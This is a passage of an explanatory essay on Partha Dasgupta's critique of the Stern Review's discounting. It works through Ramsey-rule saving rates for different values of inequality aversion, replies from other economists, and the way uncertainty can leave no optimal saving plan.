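The mathematics is the same as for extinction, but the ethics are different. If the substitute fails to arrive, people must live with the results of their ancestors' gamble, whereas extinction leaves nobody to suffer from having inherited too little.

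## How much should one generation give up for the next?

Dasgupta wants to protect earlier, poorer generations by raising inequality aversion, η, while keeping the rate of pure time preference, δ, near zero. He works out how much saving each value of η requires to determine how high η should be.

### A formula for saving

Dasgupta uses a simple economy in which output is a fixed proportion of capital, F(K) = rK, so the return r doesn't fall as people accumulate more capital. Capital includes skills, knowledge, health and ecosystems as well as machines and buildings.

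Under the Ramsey rule, consumption grows at the rate (r − δ)/η, and on the best plan capital grows at that rate too. If it grew more slowly, people would eventually use it all up. If it grew faster, they would be building up capital that nobody ever benefits from. People who save a share s of their output add srK to their capital each year, so capital grows at the rate sr. Setting sr equal to (r − δ)/η gives the best saving rate:

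s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

The table uses r = 4% and δ = 0.1%. The last column shows how long consumption takes to reach the level the first generation could have had by saving nothing.

| η | Saving rate | Growth of consumption | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 3.9% | 95 |
| 2 | 49% | 1.95% | 34 |
| 3 | 32.5% | 1.3% | 30 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.98% | 29 |

The first row uses the Stern Review's values. People start by living on 2.5% of their income and saving the other 97.5%, and almost a century passes before anyone is better off than if nobody had saved. In his 2006 comment on the Review, Dasgupta called this saving rate "patently absurd". Britain was then saving about 15% of its output.

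The formula also gives the same saving rate for a destitute country as for a rich one, because it does not include the initial stock of capital. When η = 1, people should consume a fraction δ of their capital each year, here one thousandth, whether capital returns 2% or 10%. In 2008 Dasgupta took this insensitivity to the return as a warning that η = 1 is bad ethics, and proposed values of 2 to 3 or more.

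He repeats the exercise in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with r = 5%. Cline's values imply a saving rate of 67%, which is more than any country saves, and Nordhaus's imply 40%, which China has reached. But setting δ = 0 and η = 2.5 also gives 40%, so a feasible saving rate doesn't require Nordhaus's high δ.

### A poor person and a rich one

The same η applies to people alive at the same time, so Dasgupta tests it by comparing two people, one living on $360 a year and the other on $36,000. If η = 1, a 1% loss is equally bad for both. If η = 2, a 1% loss to the poorer person, or $3.60, is as bad as a 50% loss to the richer one, or about $18,000. If η = 3, the same $3.60 loss is as bad as a 93% loss to the richer person, which would leave them with $2,520.

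Dasgupta suspects that few people would accept even the trade-off at η = 2, but he doesn't lower η in response. He argues that people's views on such transfers also reflect a concern about incentives, which the comparison between the two people leaves out, so he puts more trust in the saving test. This is a little convenient, since a critic could just as easily keep the comparison and discard the saving test because it relies on an unrealistic economy.

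### Is the problem η or the model?

Stern made roughly that complaint when he replied that the 97% figure came from a very artificial model. Dasgupta agreed, but said that nobody can tell which assumption is responsible for the results of a large climate model, so ethical values have to be tried out in simple ones. He also thinks that a sound value for η should give reasonable results in any economy that could exist, as well as in the one people believe they live in.

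The economist Brad DeLong objected that the model leaves out technical progress that doesn't depend on saving. Arnold Kling, who quotes DeLong in a 2006 post on Econlib, explains that with such progress of 3% a year, the saving rate falls to about 22%. With Stern's values, consumption should grow by 3.9% a year. If technical progress provides 3 points of that, saving has to provide only 0.9, which takes 22.5% of output at a 4% return.

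Dasgupta answers that his definition of capital already includes knowledge, so growth that comes from research and education is a return on investment. If progress came without investment, on top of a constant return, consumption could grow faster and faster, and he knows of no economy that has sustained this. Kling also doubts that progress without investment could be as high as 3%. DeLong agreed with Dasgupta that η was the crucial choice and that the Review should have tried values from 1 to 5.

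Quiggin (2006), in *The equity premium and the Stern Review*, questions the 4% return. Safe government bonds pay only 1% or 2%, and nobody has an unlimited supply of safe investments at 4%. A lower return alone does not make η = 1 plausible, since the formula still gives a saving rate of 90% when r = 1%. The limit on investments matters more, because if each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before, further saving eventually becomes less worthwhile.

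Smith (2009), in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, works out what happens then. In the standard growth model, capital has diminishing returns and earns a fixed share of output, a, while technical progress drives long-run growth at the rate g. Suppose that capital does not wear out and population is constant. Capital must grow at g, so people save gK each year, or gK/Y as a share of output Y. The return on capital is r = aY/K, which makes the saving rate ag/r. Replacing r with δ + ηg, from the Ramsey rule, gives

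s = ag/(δ + ηg)

With a = 0.3, a common estimate for physical capital, and Stern's figures of g = 1.3%, δ = 0.1% and η = 1, people save 28% of output. The next table adds higher values of η and a much broader definition of capital, which earns 80% of output.

| Capital's share of output | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 39% | 26% |

The argument about η is therefore partly about how much growth comes from investment in capital. If people can invest in almost everything that raises output, Dasgupta's worry about η = 1 is justified. If much of growth comes from other sources, η = 1 implies a demanding but bearable saving rate, and η = 3 implies a lower rate than Britain's at the time.

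Smith points out that defining capital broadly does not by itself justify assuming a constant return, since every kind of capital, including machines, would have to keep its productivity as people accumulated more of it. Another reason to doubt a constant return is that, in Dasgupta's own work with Heal, the return on capital falls as an exhaustible resource runs out. The 97.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that η = 1 leads to terrible recommendations in the actual economy, though it shows that this can happen in a possible one.

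Smith also ran Stern's values through DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. The best saving rate never exceeded 32%, and for the year 2155 it was 26%. Under the values Nordhaus was using by the time Smith wrote, δ = 1.5% and η = 2, the 2155 rate was 21%. According to Smith, Stern has since said that with hindsight he would choose η = 2, the bottom of Dasgupta's range.

Dasgupta's broader complaint in 2006 was that Stern's call for strong action rested more on his ethical values than on any new climate science. Nordhaus had given Dasgupta estimates of the damage done by an extra ton of carbon. The figure was about $310 in the Review and about $13 in Nordhaus's DICE model, but it rose to about $150 when DICE used the Review's δ. Both models used η = 1, so δ accounts for much of the gap. The rest, between $150 and $310, must come from other differences between them.

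### Markets or philosophers?

Nordhaus chooses δ and η to fit observed interest rates, growth and saving. Dasgupta calls this "an interesting, democratic move" because it relies on people's everyday choices. According to Dasgupta, Broome replies that democracy requires debate and deliberation as well as voting. Dasgupta answers that citizens do debate and read newspapers, and doubts that taxpayers would agree with Broome.

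Dasgupta's own objection is again that market returns leave out climate damage. Market returns also don't determine δ and η separately. If r is 4.3% and growth is 1.3%, Nordhaus's δ of 3% and η of 1 satisfy the Ramsey rule, but so do a δ of 0.4% and an η of 3. Economists have to get one of the two values from other data. It is also doubtful that households maximise Ramsey's sum, and unclear which market return to use. Quiggin puts the historical return after inflation at about 1% a year on American government bonds and 7% on shares. Reasonable values of η explain at most half a percentage point of that difference.

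Cline and Stern took η from studies of consumers but δ from moral philosophers, which Dasgupta calls "neither good economics nor good philosophy". Dasgupta comes close to doing the same. He follows the philosophers on δ and cites the economist Robert Hall's estimate, based on American consumers, that η is between 2 and 4. But he offers Hall's estimate only as support for readers who want evidence from behaviour. His main argument for a higher η is the saving test.

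Other economists have based δ and η on the public's preferences. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) uses the attitudes to time and risk of almost 80,000 people in 76 countries, whereas Weitzman had surveyed economists. The method gives patient people more influence over more distant years, because impatient people place almost no value on what happens then.

Using attitudes to risk to set η assumes that people feel the same way about risk as about inequality. In *Siblings, not triplets* (2009), Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues asked more than 3,000 people about risk, inequality between people alive today and inequality over time. The answers were only weakly correlated. Dasgupta worries that, with δ near zero, η has to do "an awful lot of work for a single number". He suggests that economists try letting η rise with consumption, since they hold it constant only to make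 the mathematics easier.

Heal, Dasgupta's co-author on exhaustible resources, has come to think that some of these disagreements are permanent. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) criticise both the market and ethical approaches and propose formal ways to combine people's conflicting views. The most promising methods all lead to very low discount rates for risk-free benefits in the distant future.

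Dasgupta's values give higher rates than most experts recommend. His range for ρ, 2.6% to 3.9% at 1.3% growth, includes the British Treasury's initial 3.5%. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed 197 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2015) and found a median long-term recommendation of 2% and a mean of 2.25%. At the same growth rate and with δ = 0, a rate of 2% corresponds to an η of about 1.5, the value Cline chose. The experts may, however, have expected different growth or allowed for risk. A later study found that philosophers largely agree with economists on climate policy, but for different reasons, according to the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations*.

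### Why not help today's poor first?

A high η makes it harder to argue that rich countries should pay for climate policy. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that these countries express great concern about future victims of climate change but give little aid to poor people now. By Dasgupta's rough figures, an average person in the rich world consumes 20 times as much as one in the poor world. An extra dollar is then worth 20 times as much to the poorer person if η = 1, 400 times as much if η = 2 and 8,000 times as much if η = 3. Schelling concluded that it would be fairer and more efficient to invest in poor countries now and deal with the climate later, when people are richer.

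Dasgupta replies that people have a special responsibility for harm they cause. If later generations inherit a badly damaged planet, people alive today, especially those in rich countries, will be partly to blame. Present poverty has many causes besides colonialism and unfair trade, including bad government and social conflict. Outsiders can do little about these without violating other countries' autonomy. He notes that the rich in Western democracies already give up far more than 2% of their income for redistribution within their own countries. In 1976 Stern himself inferred an η of 2 from British income tax rates.

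Dasgupta admits that this argument is not airtight. Its main strength is that a rich country can cut its emissions without relying on anyone else's government, whereas aid may depend on the government that receives it. But the argument also gives Schelling's view some support. In Ramsey's formula, a dollar's value depends on how poor the recipient is and when they live, not on who caused the poverty. If responsibility justifies helping tomorrow's poor before today's, then part of the case for climate policy does not depend on δ or η.

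### When the future is uncertain

So far, a higher η has always meant less saving. When the future is uncertain, it can mean more, because η also measures aversion to risk. The more a planner dislikes people being very poor, the more reason they have to save in case things go badly. This was why Dasgupta criticised the Stern Review for not testing other values of η. A higher η could have justified spending either more or less on the climate, depending on whether the danger of disaster outweighed the expected growth.

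To study this, he uses a model by the economists David Levhari and T. N. Srinivasan, in which the return on capital varies randomly from year to year. If r is now the average return and σ measures how widely returns vary (the standard deviation of the logarithm of 1 plus the return), the best saving rate is approximately

s = (r − δ)/(ηr) + (η − 1)σ²/(2r)

The first term is the earlier formula, which falls as η rises. The second term represents precautionary saving, which is zero when η = 1 and rises with η. The table again uses an average return of 4% and δ = 0.1%.

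| σ | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 49% | 32.5% |
| 3.8% | 97.5% | 51% | 36% |
| 7.3% | 97.5% | 55% | 46% |
| 14% | 97.5% | 73% | 82% |

(Dasgupta's paper prints 52% and 38% where the second row has 51% and 36%, and 48% where the third has 46%, but his formula gives the figures shown here.)

The planner with η = 3 saves less than the one with η = 2 when returns vary little, but saves more once σ exceeds about 11%.

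Uncertainty about consumption growth also lowers the rate at which a planner should discount a benefit that is certain to arrive. The rate becomes δ + ηg − η²v/2, where g is now the average growth rate and v is the variance of growth. With δ = 0, η = 3 and average growth of 1.3%, the rate is 3.9% if there is no uncertainty. It falls to about 3.5% if growth has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and to about 2.3% if the standard deviation is 6 points.

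### When there is no best plan

As σ rises further, the best saving rate given by the formula reaches 100%, at a σ of about 16% when η = 3 and about 20% when η = 2. Beyond that point, whatever share people save, saving more would increase expected wellbeing. But if they save everything, nobody ever consumes anything, which is the worst possible outcome. There is therefore no best plan, and without one Dasgupta sees no way to define discount rates or to compare the costs and benefits of projects.

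The breakdown occurs because, with η above 1, wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a small chance of near-starvation can outweigh everything else. Weitzman had found a similar problem, known as his "dismal" result. *Discounting, risk and inequality* (2014) explains that the discount rate becomes infinitely negative if there is a high enough chance of catastrophes that make an extra unit of consumption infinitely valuable. Weitzman's argument relied on extreme outcomes being unusually likely, whereas Dasgupta's breakdown happens even when they are as rare as in an ordinary bell curve.

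Dasgupta considers several ways to avoid the problem. A planner could ignore the very worst outcomes, but nobody knows which ones to exclude. Stopping the calculation at some future date would be just as arbitrary. Setting a floor on how bad a life can be would work too, but economists have little experience with such formulas. A value of η close enough to 1 always avoids the problem, but he rejects this as a technical fix because it would bring back the saving rates he found absurd.

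Dasgupta concludes that formal models are of limited use in the economics of climate change. Records of past climate are a poor guide to a much hotter world, and some of the damage would be irreversible. He writes that someone can reasonably believe humanity should spend far more than the 2% of rich countries' output that Stern proposed, even if they cannot justify this with a model. He is right that a failed calculation is no reason to do little, but it does not support any particular amount of spending either. The planner in his model chooses how much to save in general, not how much to spend on the climate. The case for strong action therefore has to rest on judgements about which disasters are plausible and how far cutting emissions would reduce the risk.
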